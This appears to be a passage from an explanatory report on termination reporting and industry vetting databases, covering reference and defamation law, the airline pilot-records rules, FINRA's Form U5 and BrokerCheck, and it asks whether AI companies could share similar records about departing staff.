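# Mandatory termination reporting and shared industry vetting databases: finance, nuclear power and the case for AI companies

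## Why employers stay silent about departures, and how some industries make them speak

Mandatory termination reporting requires an employer to record why a worker left and to pass the record to a regulator, later employers or the public. A shared vetting database lets companies in one industry record whom they trust with sensitive work and look up one another's decisions when they consider the same person. The United States has both. A brokerage must file a notice, Form U5, within 30 days of a broker's departure and explain the circumstances of a dismissal (American Bar Association, 2018). Nuclear plants consult one another's access decisions through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). Airlines must check a pilot's record with earlier employers before the pilot flies for them. In this report, a departure record is any such entry that tells later employers why a person left or lost access.

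The question now arises for AI companies because their researchers and engineers move between rival firms, taking knowledge of valuable models and their security. A company that dismisses someone for copying model files has the same reasons as any other employer to keep quiet when a rival asks for a reference.

### The hiring-information problem

In an invented case, a data-storage firm called Harrow dismisses a systems administrator named Pike because its logs show customer files going to his private drive. Tilbury, a competitor, asks Harrow for a reference. Harrow confirms only Pike's job title and dates of employment, Tilbury hires him, and within a year he has sold Tilbury's customer files. Harrow bears none of the loss, which falls on Tilbury and its customers.

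In another version of this case, a colleague had used Pike's login, but Harrow never checked and tells Tilbury that Pike is a thief. Tilbury hires somebody else and loses little. Pike loses this job and perhaps every later one for which an employer calls Harrow. Harrow again loses nothing, unless Pike sues.

The law professor J. Hoult Verkerke wrote in *Legal Regulation of Employment Reference Practices* (1998) that a former employer who gives a frank reference bears the risk of liability, while the new employer gets all the benefit. His term for what happens in the first version of Pike's story is "churning", in which a worker moves from job to job without finding a better fit. The second version is "scarring", in which employers turn away someone who would have done the work well. Some employers go beyond silence and praise a bad employee to be rid of him, or promise a good reference in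 exchange for a quiet resignation to avoid a wrongful-dismissal suit.

Courts have seldom held employers liable for either practice. Verkerke cites a Michigan appeals court that found no duty to reveal an employee's 24 disciplinary warnings, some of them for violence. But in 1997 the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against officials from three earlier employers who had praised a school administrator and left out a long history of sexual misconduct charges. The court limited such claims to letters that amount to an actual misrepresentation and create a foreseeable, substantial risk of physical harm. An employer who confirms only a job title and dates of employment runs almost no risk under either ruling.

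*Opening the Channels of Communication Among Employers* (Oliver, 1999) cites a 1995 poll by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) in which 63 percent of personnel managers refused to give information about former employees for fear of lawsuits. Verkerke took a less bleak view of SHRM's figures from that year. For nine of eleven kinds of information, fewer than half of employers thought they received too little. The shortage was in information about misconduct, with 54 percent saying they received too little about violent or bizarre behavior, compared with 1 percent for dates of employment. These figures are three decades old, though a briefing from the Wisconsin Legislature describes the same practice of disclosing only names, titles, dates and salaries.

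Employers use fuller information when they can get it. *The Value of Reference Letters* reports a résumé experiment in which a letter from a former employer raised callbacks by more than 60 percent, because it helped firms identify more able applicants. But those letters gave evidence of skill, and a former employer has much less to fear from praising a worker than from warning about one.

### Defamation and the two privileges

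Employers usually fear being sued for defamation. *Defamation*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists what a plaintiff typically has to prove. The statement must be false and harm the person's reputation. The speaker must have communicated it to somebody else without a privilege to do so, and must have been at least negligent about its truth. Some kinds of statement also require proof of a specific loss. Pure opinion usually doesn't count as defamation, but as Justia's *Privileges and Other Legal Defenses to Defamation Lawsuits* explains, labeling a false assertion of fact an opinion doesn't make it one. Harrow's statement that Pike is a thief would meet the test. "I would not hire him again" is harder to classify, because a listener may infer that it rests on an undisclosed fact.

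Truth is a complete defense, but the employer may have to prove it at trial, so even an honest employer can spend years paying for litigation before it wins. Verkerke cites a 1985 Pennsylvania case in which the employer had recorded "lack of cooperation" as the reason for a dismissal. The worker testified that the real reason was professional jealousy, and the court treated his testimony as enough evidence for the claim to proceed.

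A privilege protects some statements even when they turn out to be false. Judge Graffeo (2007), in *Rosenberg v MetLife, Inc*, a decision of New York's highest court, set out the two kinds:

- **Qualified privilege** covers a statement that someone fairly makes in carrying out a duty or in pursuing a legitimate interest. The speaker loses it by acting with malice, which here means spite, knowledge that the statement is false, or reckless disregard of whether it is.
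- **Absolute privilege** defeats the claim altogether, even if the speaker lied. Courts generally reserve it for people taking part in a public function, such as witnesses and legislators, so that fear of a lawsuit does not affect how they perform it.

An ordinary job reference gets qualified privilege, on the theory that the old and new employers share an interest in knowing about the applicant. The New York court voted four to two to give Form U5 absolute privilege, reasoning that the form is compulsory and often starts a regulator's investigation. Judge Pigott dissented, arguing that truth and a qualified privilege already protect an honest firm, and that firms had sometimes used false notices to retaliate against people who left.

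That disagreement is about a trade-off that Verkerke considered inescapable. Stronger protection for employers should lead them to share more information, but it also gives them less reason to check it. In Pike's case, only the threat of a lawsuit makes Harrow bear any of the harm from a careless accusation. Verkerke found no evidence that raising or lowering the standard of proof would strike a better balance, and he favored leaving the qualified privilege for references roughly as it was.

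State legislatures have passed laws to encourage employers to speak about former workers. Alaska's law, reproduced with others of its type in *Exploring Policies to Prevent "Passing the Harasser" in Higher Education* (Serio, Blamey and colleagues, 2023), protects good-faith disclosures about job performance. According to SHRM's *Can Employers Give a Bad Reference for a Former Employee?*, Hawaii's law presumes good faith and covers job-related opinions, while Arkansas's requires the worker's written consent and covers only listed items. These laws haven't changed employers' behavior much. Most states already had them when *Job Reference Immunity Statutes* (Cooper, 2001) found that "no comment" and name-and-dates policies persisted. One likely reason is that a worker can rebut the presumption of good faith, so a suit remains possible. Another is that immunity makes speaking less risky but doesn't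 give the former employer anything to gain from it.

### Duties to disclose

If protection does not persuade employers to speak, a legislature can order them to. Around 1900, several states passed "service letter" laws to protect workers, entitling departing employees to a letter truthfully stating why they had left. Missouri's legislature acted in 1905, after railroads and other corporations routinely wrote to applicants' last employers and rejected applicants if the answers did not satisfy them. By Verkerke's count, only three states (Missouri, Montana and Minnesota) still had a general law of this kind with real force in 1998.

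Verkerke opposed a general duty to disclose, arguing that employers could evade it by keeping fewer records and that victims of later misconduct would sue every past employer in search of one who had known. He made an exception for high-risk occupations, where one bad hire can kill people, and suggested narrow duties to report facts that others can verify, such as a pilot's drug and alcohol tests.

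By then Congress had already imposed a much broader duty on airlines. On December 13, 1994, American Eagle Flight 3379 crashed about four nautical miles short of the runway at Raleigh-Durham, killing thirteen passengers and both crew members. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *House Report 104-684* (1996) recounted that an earlier employer had forced the pilot out for poor flying, and that American Eagle hired him four days later without knowing this. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended background checks three times before the crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had declined each time, mainly because of cost. The committee counted four fatal accidents in under ten years involving pilots with poor records that their airlines had not discovered. The FAA's *PRIA Background* later put the number at at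 least seven between 1987 and 1994.

Those accidents show that airlines hired pilots without knowing how they had performed at previous employers, but not that shared records would have prevented the crashes. Investigators blamed the crash of Flight 3379 on the captain's response to what he wrongly believed was an engine failure. They also faulted American Eagle's management for failing to document and correct weaknesses in its pilots' performance, so the airline had missed warnings that were available without a previous employer's records.

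Congress passed the Pilot Records Improvement Act in October 1996. The committee's version required a hiring airline to obtain five years of records from a pilot's previous airlines, including examiners' evaluations, disciplinary actions and any resignation or termination. Airlines had told the committee that they feared lawsuits, so the bill limited pilots' right to sue over their records. In return, airlines needed a pilot's written consent to release the records, and the pilot could see them and submit corrections before the final hiring decision. Pilots could still sue if an airline had knowingly supplied false information. The committee wanted that exception so that a manager with a grudge could not ruin a good pilot's career.

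The terms have since moved in the airlines' favor. Under the U.S. Code (2023), an airline may require an applicant to sign a release from liability and may refuse to hire anyone who will not. After signing, the pilot can sue only if the person who supplied the information knew it was false and had also maintained it in violation of a federal criminal statute. Because a lie alone is not enough, this protection is closer to an absolute privilege than a qualified one. The committee had preferred exchanges between airlines to a new government system, but Congress later ordered the FAA to build a central database, and the FAA's *Pilot Records Database Final Rule* (2021) set out the move to it. Records also last longer than before, because the database keeps an entry until the FAA learns that the pilot has died.

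### Two senses of due process

Workers who dispute a departure record often say that the employer denied them "due process". In constitutional law, this is what the government must provide before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. The National Constitution Center lists the minimum as notice, an opportunity to be heard and an impartial tribunal. But the Supreme Court reads the Fourteenth Amendment as a limit on government action alone, as the Heritage Foundation explains, so a private employer does not violate the Constitution merely by entering an unfair record in a private database.

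In regulated industries, it can be hard to separate private conduct from government conduct. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials on US law, describes disputes over contractors that perform government functions, companies that act jointly with officials, and bodies inside heavily regulated systems. In each, the court has to decide whether to attribute the private party's conduct to the government. A worker has a stronger argument for attributing a database entry to the government if a federal rule required it than if two companies agreed to share names.

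In its looser sense, due process means fair procedure, which any organization can offer even when the Constitution doesn't require it. Judge Henry Friendly drew up a well-known list of its elements in 1975. FIRE, a civil-liberties group that applies the list outside government, gives them in order of priority, and the first three are an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and a chance to argue against it. For a departure record, the employer would tell the person what it intends to enter and why, the person could answer, and someone other than the accusing employer would settle the dispute. The pilot-records statute meets part of that standard. Pilots can read their records and comment on them, but the statute's record-sharing provisions don't name anyone independent to settle disputes.

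### What a shared system can carry

How much procedure a scheme needs depends partly on what it circulates. The fullest option is the whole investigation file, including interview notes, computer logs and the names of witnesses. If Tilbury had seen Harrow's file, it might have noticed that the logs identified Pike's login but not the person typing. But the file would also expose the colleagues who gave evidence and the customers whose data went missing, and it would give Harrow more statements to defend. Pilot records are less complete than a full file, but they include examiners' comments as well as results.

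An access status contains much less information, showing only that a company granted, refused or ended a person's permission to enter a sensitive place or system. Nuclear plants exchange these statuses through PADS. The entry "Harrow ended Pike's access" is true even if Pike did nothing wrong, and truth defeats a defamation claim, although Pike could argue that readers will infer misconduct from it. Verkerke noticed that defamation law leaves a similar gap with staffing agencies, which can keep a person out of work merely by declining to recommend him. Where defamation law helps so little, the person depends on whatever right of appeal the scheme provides.

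The reason for leaving on Form U5 is a partial disclosure. The next employer can ask about it and the worker can rebut it, but it reduces a disputed investigation to a line or two. Verkerke warned that partial disclosure can be worse than none, because a rule can force an employer to report that a complaint exists but not to share its private judgment of whether the complaint was credible. In the New York case, MetLife wrote in its notice that the broker "appeared to have violated" company policies and called him a "possible accessory" to money laundering violations. According to the dissent, no agency took any action that would have let him contest those words. When he joined another firm five months later, he repeated them on his own registration form, with his denial underneath.

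## What a brokerage must report when someone leaves: Form U5

MetLife's notice about its broker was a Form U5, the Uniform Termination Notice for Securities Industry Registration. People who sell securities for a US brokerage must register before they start work. A Form U4 opens the registration and a Form U5 closes it. Both go to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerages must join and which regulates them under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversight. FINRA stores the forms in the Central Registration Depository (CRD), a database it shares with state regulators, and publishes part of the contents on a free website, BrokerCheck.

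A brokerage therefore can't keep quiet as Harrow did about Pike, and several groups use what it reports. According to FINRA's *Obligation to Provide Timely, Complete and Accurate Information on Form U5* (2010), usually called Regulatory Notice 10-39, FINRA uses the forms to identify people who have broken its rules. State regulators use them in licensing decisions, other brokerages use them in hiring, and investors see some of the information on BrokerCheck.

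### The deadline and the kinds of filing

A firm must file Form U5 within 30 days after the person's last day, whatever the reason for the departure, according to FINRA's overview for firms, *Form U5*. The firm must send the person a copy when it files. The rule gives nobody a right to see a draft, so people may first learn of an accusation when the regulator already has it. In 1998, FINRA's predecessor proposed letting people ask for changes before the filing. The plan would also have given firms some protection from lawsuits. FINRA's predecessor later withdrew it, according to *Comments on Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025), a letter to FINRA from two Michigan brokerages, Sigma Financial Corporation and Parkland Securities.

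When someone leaves, the firm makes a full filing, which ends all of the person's registrations. It also makes a full filing when someone stays but moves to a job that needs no registration (FINRA, *Accessing Form U5 in FinPro*, 2025). A partial filing ends only some registrations, for example when a broker keeps her job but stops serving clients in Ohio. It doesn't include a reason or answers to the questions about misconduct. An amendment corrects or updates an earlier filing.

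### The reason for leaving

Section 3 of Form U5, FINRA's *Uniform Termination Notice for Securities Industry Registration* (2009), lists five possible reasons for leaving: voluntary, discharged, permitted to resign, other and deceased. A firm must add a written explanation if it ticks "discharged", "permitted to resign" or "other", but it doesn't have to describe the circumstances if it ticks "voluntary" (Bressler, Amery & Ross, *A Question of Privilege*).

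That difference gives a firm a reason to prefer "voluntary" when the facts are unclear. "Permitted to resign" fits a broker whose manager let him quit to avoid dismissal, while "voluntary" fits one who found a better job. Many departures fall between the two. A broker may resign because he expects an accusation that nobody has made yet, and a firm that suspects this may be glad to let him go without writing anything down. If the form had only Section 3, it would not record the firm's suspicion.

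### The disclosure questions

Section 7 of Form U5 covers misconduct separately from the reason for leaving. It has six groups of questions, and a firm that answers "yes" to any of them must generally fill in another page of details.

Four of the groups concern events outside the firm: investigations by a government body or an industry regulator (7A), criminal charges and convictions (7C), regulators' disciplinary actions (7D), and customers' complaints and lawsuits (7E). A firm must report some customer complaints as soon as it receives them in writing, and others only if they end in a settlement of $15,000 or more. FINRA's *Form U4 and U5 Interpretive Questions and Answers* (2013) says that firms must report the terms of a customer settlement even if the parties agreed to keep them secret.

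The other two groups can turn on suspicion alone:

- **Question 7B** covers anyone who is under internal review, or was when they left, for fraud, wrongful taking of property, or breaking investment-related laws, rules or industry standards of conduct.
- **Question 7F** covers anyone who resigned, was permitted to resign or lost their job after allegations of the same kinds of misconduct, or of failing to supervise others properly.

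Both questions apply whether or not the person did anything wrong, and even if they left by choice. SIFMA's *Employee Misconduct* (2020), an outline from the securities industry's trade association, confirms that a firm must disclose a pending review even when the employee resigned voluntarily.

The threshold for reporting a firm's own review is lower than the one for official investigations. Under the forms' definitions, a FINRA inquiry counts as an investigation only after staff have told the person that they intend to recommend formal disciplinary action. Subpoenas, preliminary requests for information and arrests that lead to no charge don't count. A firm's own review doesn't have to reach a comparable stage, so a firm's early doubts about a broker can enter the database when a regulator's would not.

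FINRA has tried to limit what firms report as an internal review. *Individual Form Filing* (2015), its guide to the electronic form, says that 7B is generally for compliance matters and that firms should leave out competitive matters and employment disputes. The person reviewed can reply in up to 4,000 characters in the second part of the internal review page, after signing a statement that the account is accurate and complete. This reply covers only the internal review, so someone who wants to answer a "yes" under 7F has to do it elsewhere, as MetLife's former broker did on his next registration form.

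### How much a firm has to write

FINRA issued Notice 10-39 to stop firms from answering questions like these narrowly. It told firms to answer each question independently, so a firm that explains in Section 3 that it dismissed a broker for taking a client's money must still answer Questions 7B and 7F. A firm also may not "parse" the wording to avoid answering "yes" if the facts would lead a reasonable person to do so.

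FINRA explained in the notice that question 7F applies whoever made the allegation, so a firm cannot answer "no" just because the accusation came from someone else. In FINRA's example, a company affiliated with a brokerage accuses a broker of fraud and dismisses him. If the brokerage then dismisses him too, it must answer "yes".

A firm may have to report conduct even if it did not involve securities or the firm's customers. FINRA told firms to read "investment-related" broadly, to include banking, insurance, commodities and real estate, and said that several questions on the form apply even when no customer of the firm was involved.

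FINRA's notice also says the explanation must contain enough detail for a reasonable person to understand what happened. "Violated firm policy" is not enough. The firm has to identify the policy and describe the conduct, for example by writing that the broker borrowed $8,000 from a client although the firm bans such loans. A later employer can then ask the broker about the loan and judge how serious it was. But the added detail also increases the firm's legal exposure, because it includes more factual claims that the broker can dispute in a defamation case.

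### The duty to amend

If a firm learns that a Form U5 it filed is inaccurate or incomplete, it has 30 days to file an amendment, and FINRA says in its published answers that this duty "does not lapse". Firms do not have to monitor their former brokers indefinitely, and they must report criminal charges and regulators' actions that begin after the departure only if the responsible authority has notified them directly.

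Whenever an internal review ends, FINRA expects the brokerage to amend the Form U5 with at least the end date and the findings, along with any changes to the other answers.

Firms can also change the departure date and the reason for leaving on the form. FINRA's *SEC Approval of Proposed Changes to Forms U4 and U5* (2009) allowed this if the firm explains the change. FINRA then notifies other regulators and the person's current brokerage, and the original entry stays in the filing history. A firm therefore can't easily rewrite a record unnoticed, for instance as a favor in a settlement, but a corrected mistake also remains visible to anyone with access to the history.

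### An example: resigning during a review

Suppose a broker named Moreno works for a brokerage called Baxter. On March 2 a client calls to say that Moreno forged her signature on a form moving money between her accounts. Baxter opens a review that day. SIFMA's outline notes that firms don't have to tell employees about a review and should consider whether doing so could hinder it, so Baxter says nothing to Moreno. He has already been talking to a rival firm, Colby, and resigns for a better-paid job there. His last day is March 20, which gives Baxter until April 19 to make a full filing.

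The table shows what Baxter would enter in April and, for each of two possible outcomes, what it would enter after finishing the review on June 10.

| Part of the form | First filing, April | Review finds forgery | Review clears Moreno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3, reason | Voluntary, with no explanation | No change | No change |
| 7B, internal review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal review page | Opened March 2; client denies signing a transfer form; pending | Ended June 10; Moreno signed for clients on four forms | Ended June 10; the client's husband had signed the form |
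| 7E, customer complaints | No | No, unless the client complains in writing or Baxter settles for $15,000 or more | No |
| 7F, left after allegations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Baxter can tick "voluntary" because Moreno chose to leave and nobody pressured him. If it turned out that Moreno's manager had told him to quit or be dismissed, Baxter would have to change the reason to "permitted to resign" and explain both the departure and the correction.

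The client's call is enough for a "yes" under 7F, because she accused Moreno of misconduct before he resigned. It isn't enough for 7E, where an unsettled complaint counts only if the customer makes it in writing. Two people accused of the same conduct can therefore have different records if one client wrote and the other telephoned.

The final column matters most to an innocent broker. Baxter must report that the review cleared Moreno, but both "yes" answers remain accurate as the questions are worded, because he was under review when he left and he left after an allegation. Only readers who go on to the details will learn that the allegation was wrong.

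Moreno receives his copy when Baxter files the form, and he may first learn of the accusation from it. He can add his statement to the internal review page. If he finds an error elsewhere in the form, FINRA advises people in his position to notify the former employer, which in his case is also the accuser.

Colby learns of the matter by checking the CRD. It needs Moreno's written consent, and Baxter receives no notice of the check. But if Colby checks on March 10 and Moreno starts work on March 23, it will have hired him on a clean record, and Baxter may file nearly four weeks later without breaking any rule. Colby would find the entries if it checked again. It should also hear of them from Moreno, because Form U4 has its own questions about terminations and he must keep his answers current. FINRA automatically notifies a current employer when the termination date or reason changes, but the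 end of the review changes neither, so Colby would not get that notice.

### Late fees and fines

When a firm submits a Form U5, the filing software checks that every required field is complete but can't verify the answers, so FINRA relies on penalties after the fact. It may charge a fee for a late form. FINRA's *1122. Filing of Misleading Information as to Membership or Registration* forbids firms and their staff to file registration information that is incomplete or inaccurate enough to mislead, or that "could in any way tend to mislead". It also requires them to correct such a filing once they have notice of the problem.

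The rule applies to individuals as well as firms. Robert D. Mitchell's *False U5 Filings*, a law firm's guide, describes a case against William Wall, the president of Wall and Company Securities. Wall reported that a representative had left voluntarily, omitted important facts about the departure, and falsely stated that the man was under neither an internal review nor a FINRA investigation. A disciplinary panel found the filing misleading. Penalties for such filings depend partly on whether they harmed a broker, another firm or anyone else. That wording is broad enough to cover false accusations as well as concealment like Wall's.

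In a larger case, FINRA fined J.P. Morgan Securities $1.1 million for failing to disclose 89 internal reviews or allegations of misconduct on time between January 2012 and April 2018. The allegations included stealing from customers, forgery and unauthorized trading. When the firm did file, it was more than two years late on average. FINRA generally has only two years after a registration ends to bring a case against the person, so by the time the firm disclosed the allegations, FINRA could no longer pursue 30 former representatives. The delays also kept the information from other brokerages and the public. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

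Most of these failures resembled Moreno's situation. According to Financial Advisor's *J.P. Morgan Securities Fined $1.1M for Keeping Mum on Reps' Misconduct Allegations*, they mainly involved people who resigned voluntarily after a review began or came under review only after leaving. In both situations, human resources staff can process an ordinary resignation without knowing what compliance staff have found. FINRA blamed inadequate procedures for identifying when the firm had to disclose something, so the case is evidence of serious under-reporting but not of a decision to hide misconduct.

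### Why firms write too little or too much

Sigma and Parkland wrote that firms have an incentive to "whitewash" Form U5, because a departing broker may sue over a frank explanation. They were asking FINRA for protection from such suits and so had reason to stress the danger, but their account is consistent with the sums involved. J.P. Morgan Securities' fine works out at about $12,400 for each late or missing disclosure. In 2022, according to their letter, arbitrators ordered the same firm to pay a single broker $1.4 million in a dispute over a Form U5. Those two figures alone would give a firm reason to write as little as it could, but it would also have to consider how likely each penalty was and what regulators might do if they decided that the omission was deliberate.

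Competition for clients creates the opposite temptation. A broker who changes firms usually hopes that clients will follow, and the old firm loses income if they do. A "yes" under 7B or 7F can make those clients hesitate, and it may lead the new firm to delay or withdraw its offer. The old firm decides when to open a review and how to describe it, and it files the form just as the two sides begin to compete. FINRA's instruction to keep competitive matters out of 7B addresses this problem, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a firm opened a review sincerely or to gain a competitive advantage.

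Retaliation is another possible motive, which Judge Pigott raised in his dissent in the MetLife case. Shaw (2026), in *Advisor wins U5 expungement after accusing Ameriprise of defamation*, reported a similar complaint from Brooke Pilant, who was at the wealth-management firm Ameriprise from 2017 to 2024. She said the firm turned against her after she raised concerns about "unethical practices". She won expungement, the removal of an entry from a broker's record. This supports her objection to the entry, but doesn't by itself establish why Ameriprise made it.

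There is little evidence on how common either kind of distortion is, and the best available figures are counts of disputes. Using FINRA's statistics, Sigma and Parkland found 89 arbitration cases alleging libel or slander on a Form U5 in 2021, 84 in 2022, 104 in 2023 and 90 in 2024. They saw no sign of a slowdown, although the 35 cases in the first five months of 2025 were fewer than in the same months of any of the previous four years. FINRA (2026) counted 5,316 new cases of all kinds between firms and their staff from 2021 through 2025, or about 1,060 a year, so claims about Form U5 make up somewhat less than a tenth of these cases.

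These counts can't show how many filings are unfair. Some brokers sue over accurate notices, and others accept false ones because they can't afford a case or don't want to draw attention to the accusation. The counts are even less useful for measuring how many filings leave out damaging information, since a broker has no reason to complain about the omission. The firm that hires him might object, but only if it discovers what the old firm knew. Such omissions usually come to light only when a regulator examines a firm's own files, as FINRA did with J.P. Morgan Securities.

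In March 2026 FINRA asked for comments on how to balance complete reporting against firms' fear of arbitration awards and brokers' need for a remedy. It has not decided whether firms should get more protection from defamation claims. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules* (2026) quotes Brian Rubin, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, on another idea under discussion, replacing the written explanations with drop-down menus. FINRA made a similar change in 2009 for details such as the type of product or sanction.

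A menu of set reasons would give brokers less wording to sue over and hostile managers less room for insinuation. It would also limit what the next employer could learn. Menus tend to produce entries like "violated firm policy", which FINRA rejected in 2010 because it doesn't tell the reader what the broker did. More specific options, such as "signed a client's name without permission", would solve part of that problem. The firm would still have to decide whether the accusation was true, and the broker could still sue if the firm chose the wrong option.

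## BrokerCheck: what is published and what it achieves

Investors see only part of what a firm writes on Form U5. FINRA's predecessor began releasing brokers' records to the public in 1988 through what FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-08* (2014) calls the Public Disclosure Program. The program's successor, BrokerCheck, received more than 29 million searches for brokers in 2014, according to *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), by the FINRA economists Qureshi and Sokobin.

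### What the public can see

Under Rule 8312, FINRA publishes the information in the latest registration forms about anyone who works for a brokerage or has done so in the past ten years, with some exceptions. Two of these cover much of Form U5: the reason for leaving in Section 3 and the internal reviews that firms report under Question 7B. Regulators can read both in the CRD, as can a brokerage with the applicant's consent. Investors can see a "yes" to Question 7F, which covers people who left after allegations of misconduct, and the details the firm gives.

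| CRD entry | Public until ten years after the person leaves the industry | Public after that |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving (Section 3) | No | No |
| Internal review (7B) | No | No |
| Departure after allegations (7F) | Yes | No |
| Customer complaint that is pending or settled | Yes | No |
| Award or judgment for a customer over sales practices | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal conviction or guilty plea | Yes | Yes |
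| Regulator's final disciplinary action | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator's investigation, later withdrawn | No | No |
| Exam scores and failed exams | No | No |

The ten-year period starts only when a person leaves the industry, so an old disciplinary action stays public for as long as the broker keeps working. After ten years, FINRA takes down most former brokers' reports. It keeps a report up if the record includes certain entries, such as a conviction or a regulator's final action. A departure after allegations is not one of these entries, so it eventually drops out of public view.

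Moreno resigned from Baxter during its review of a client's forgery allegation. Under these rules, investors learn that he left after an allegation, but not that Baxter held a review. If the review clears him, the public won't see that finding or his reply, because the internal review page is not published, unless Baxter also mentions the outcome in its details under 7F or Moreno submits a comment.

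Investors can sometimes find more by asking a state regulator than by using BrokerCheck. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained in *FINRA Withholds Critical "Red Flag" Information in Broker Background Check Disclosures* (2014) that BrokerCheck left out firings, failed exams, tax liens and other warning signs that many states release under their public-records laws. But states differ in what they release, and Qureshi and Sokobin noted that most cover only the brokers they license.

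### Comments and corrections

A broker who objects to a public entry can send FINRA a comment to appear beside it. FINRA publishes only the latest comment, and only if it relates to information shown publicly. A broker who has joined another brokerage can also give their side on a new Form U4.

Getting FINRA to change the entry is much harder. The broker has to identify a factual error and send supporting documents. If those don't settle the matter, FINRA usually asks whoever reported the information whether it is accurate, and accepts the answer. The entry also stays if the firm that reported it has closed. FINRA doesn't allow appeals, and it won't investigate a dispute that challenges the allegations behind a termination. Moreno could use this process to correct a wrong date, but not to argue that he never forged anything. FINRA may choose to leave out potentially defamatory language, but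 the rule gives brokers no right to demand it.

### From fifteen days to three

FINRA publishes most information the day after it receives it, but from 2007 it held back the disclosures on Form U5 for 15 days so that the broker could prepare a response. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-49* (2015) announced that the wait would fall to three business days on December 12, 2015. The delay had never applied to the date of departure, so under the old rule investors could see that a broker had left but had to wait two weeks to learn that he was under suspicion when he left.

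The entry appears three days after FINRA's staff finish reviewing the details, which usually takes them up to two days. It appears sooner if the broker reports the same event on Form U4, because FINRA then releases both accounts together.

FINRA argued that the change would give investors the information sooner and still let brokers comment. The SEC agreed in its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2015), adding that the change would shorten the time during which BrokerCheck showed incomplete information. The SEC received only two letters about the proposal, from PIABA and a law student, and both supported it. PIABA also wanted FINRA to stop the routine removal of customers' complaints.

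The objections came from people who advise the industry. National Law Review's *FINRA Accelerates Public Reporting* (2015) pointed out that the firm chooses when to file, while the broker must respond at very short notice. It warned that a hasty response could confuse the public further, and that responding early makes the accusation public sooner. In InvestmentNews' *BrokerCheck to post firings in three days instead of 15* (2016), the compliance consultant Peter Mafteiu said that the change pressured firms to explain terminations accurately. He doubted that it would help consumers, because so few look brokers up.

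The change hurt brokers much more than it helped investors. Because a firm still has 30 days to file, the longest ordinary delay between a broker's departure and its public explanation fell only from about 45 days to about 35, while the broker's time to prepare an answer before publication fell by roughly two-thirds. The broker can still comment later, but by then clients may have read only the firm's account.

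### Whether the records identify risky brokers

A public record could protect investors in three ways. It could predict misconduct, if people with bad entries are more likely than others to harm clients later. It could exclude those people, if firms decline to employ them because of their entries. Or it could deter misconduct, if brokers behave better because they expect it to go on their record. A record may do one of these without the others. For example, bad entries could predict misconduct, yet firms could keep hiring brokers who have them, and those brokers could keep cheating.

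The evidence is strongest for prediction. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. It counted six of FINRA's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including convictions, regulators' final actions, customer disputes that ended in payment, and departures after allegations. It left out pending and dismissed complaints. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one misconduct entry, and 0.6 percent received a new one in a typical year.

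Egan and colleagues found that 27 percent of advisers with one misconduct entry received another in the time they could observe. If misconduct occurred at random, about 2 percent would have. Because some firms sell riskier products than others, Egan and colleagues also compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county in the same year. Those with a past entry were still about five times as likely as the average adviser to receive a new one. The risk faded slowly, with 11 percent receiving another entry one year after the first and 1.5 percent nine years after. Some of the early repeats may be a single episode that produced entries in two calendar years, but that can't easily explain the higher risk nine years later.

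Qureshi and Sokobin tested the records more directly, by using each year's BrokerCheck information to predict harm to investors the next year. They studied 181,133 brokers who first registered between 2000 and 2013 and probably dealt with the public. A broker counted as harming an investor if a customer's complaint led to an award, or to a settlement above the reporting threshold of $10,000, later $15,000. Their model used past complaints, disciplinary and criminal entries, bankruptcies, employment history and other public facts. The fifth of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 55.5 percent of the harmful events, and the fifth with the lowest accounted for 3.8 percent. If the information had no predictive value, each fifth would have accounted for about 20 percent.

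The results are less helpful to an investor who has to choose one broker. When Qureshi and Sokobin flagged everyone whose predicted risk was above average, they caught 1,889 of the 2,656 harmful events, or 71 percent. They also flagged 334,126 cases in which the broker harmed no one in the following year, about 177 false alarms for each correct warning. By these figures, a flagged broker had a 0.56 percent chance of harming an investor in the next year, about five times the 0.11 percent chance for a broker who was not flagged. Because harm of this kind is rare, nearly all flagged brokers harm no one in a given year, even at this higher risk.

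They also tried adding information that FINRA keeps from the public. Exam results and old bankruptcies did not improve the predictions overall. Neither did a group of undisclosed disciplinary matters that included internal reviews, although people with such matters on file were somewhat more likely to cause harm. This partly supports keeping internal reviews private, but the test pooled them with investigations and regulatory actions that officials had dropped or dismissed, so it can't show what the reviews would have added alone. Only the records of a broker's coworkers improved the predictions, raising the share of harmful events in the riskiest fifth to 58.9 percent.

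Qureshi and Sokobin were assessing their own employer's product, partly in response to PIABA's criticism, and they could count only the harm that customers had detected and been compensated for. The consultants McCann, Qin and Yan (2016) answered that BrokerCheck was "worthless in its current hobbled form", though they thought FINRA could easily modify it so that market forces might reduce misconduct. The two views are less opposed than they sound, because economists can use the whole database and a statistical model to make predictions, while an investor reading one broker's page has neither.

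### What expungement removes

The database also loses information when brokers have entries expunged. Under FINRA's rules, arbitrators may remove a customer's complaint if it is false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or if the broker had no part in the conduct. Removal deletes the complaint from the CRD as well as BrokerCheck, so the public, regulators and future employers can no longer see it.

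Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, collected 6,660 requests that brokers filed from 2007 through 2016 to remove allegations from their records. Most of the requests concerned customer complaints. Brokers tried to remove about 12 percent of all allegations that customers and firms made against them. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits.

Brokers who won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct afterwards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because brokers who apply for expungement tend to do work that attracts complaints. In Honigsberg and Jacob's data, 72 percent of applicants dealt with retail clients, compared with 36 percent of other brokers. Still, the gap suggests that arbitrators deleted many complaints that would have helped to identify risky brokers. Some of those complaints may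 well have been false, since complaints can help predict misconduct on average even when some of them are wrong.

### Whether firms turn people away

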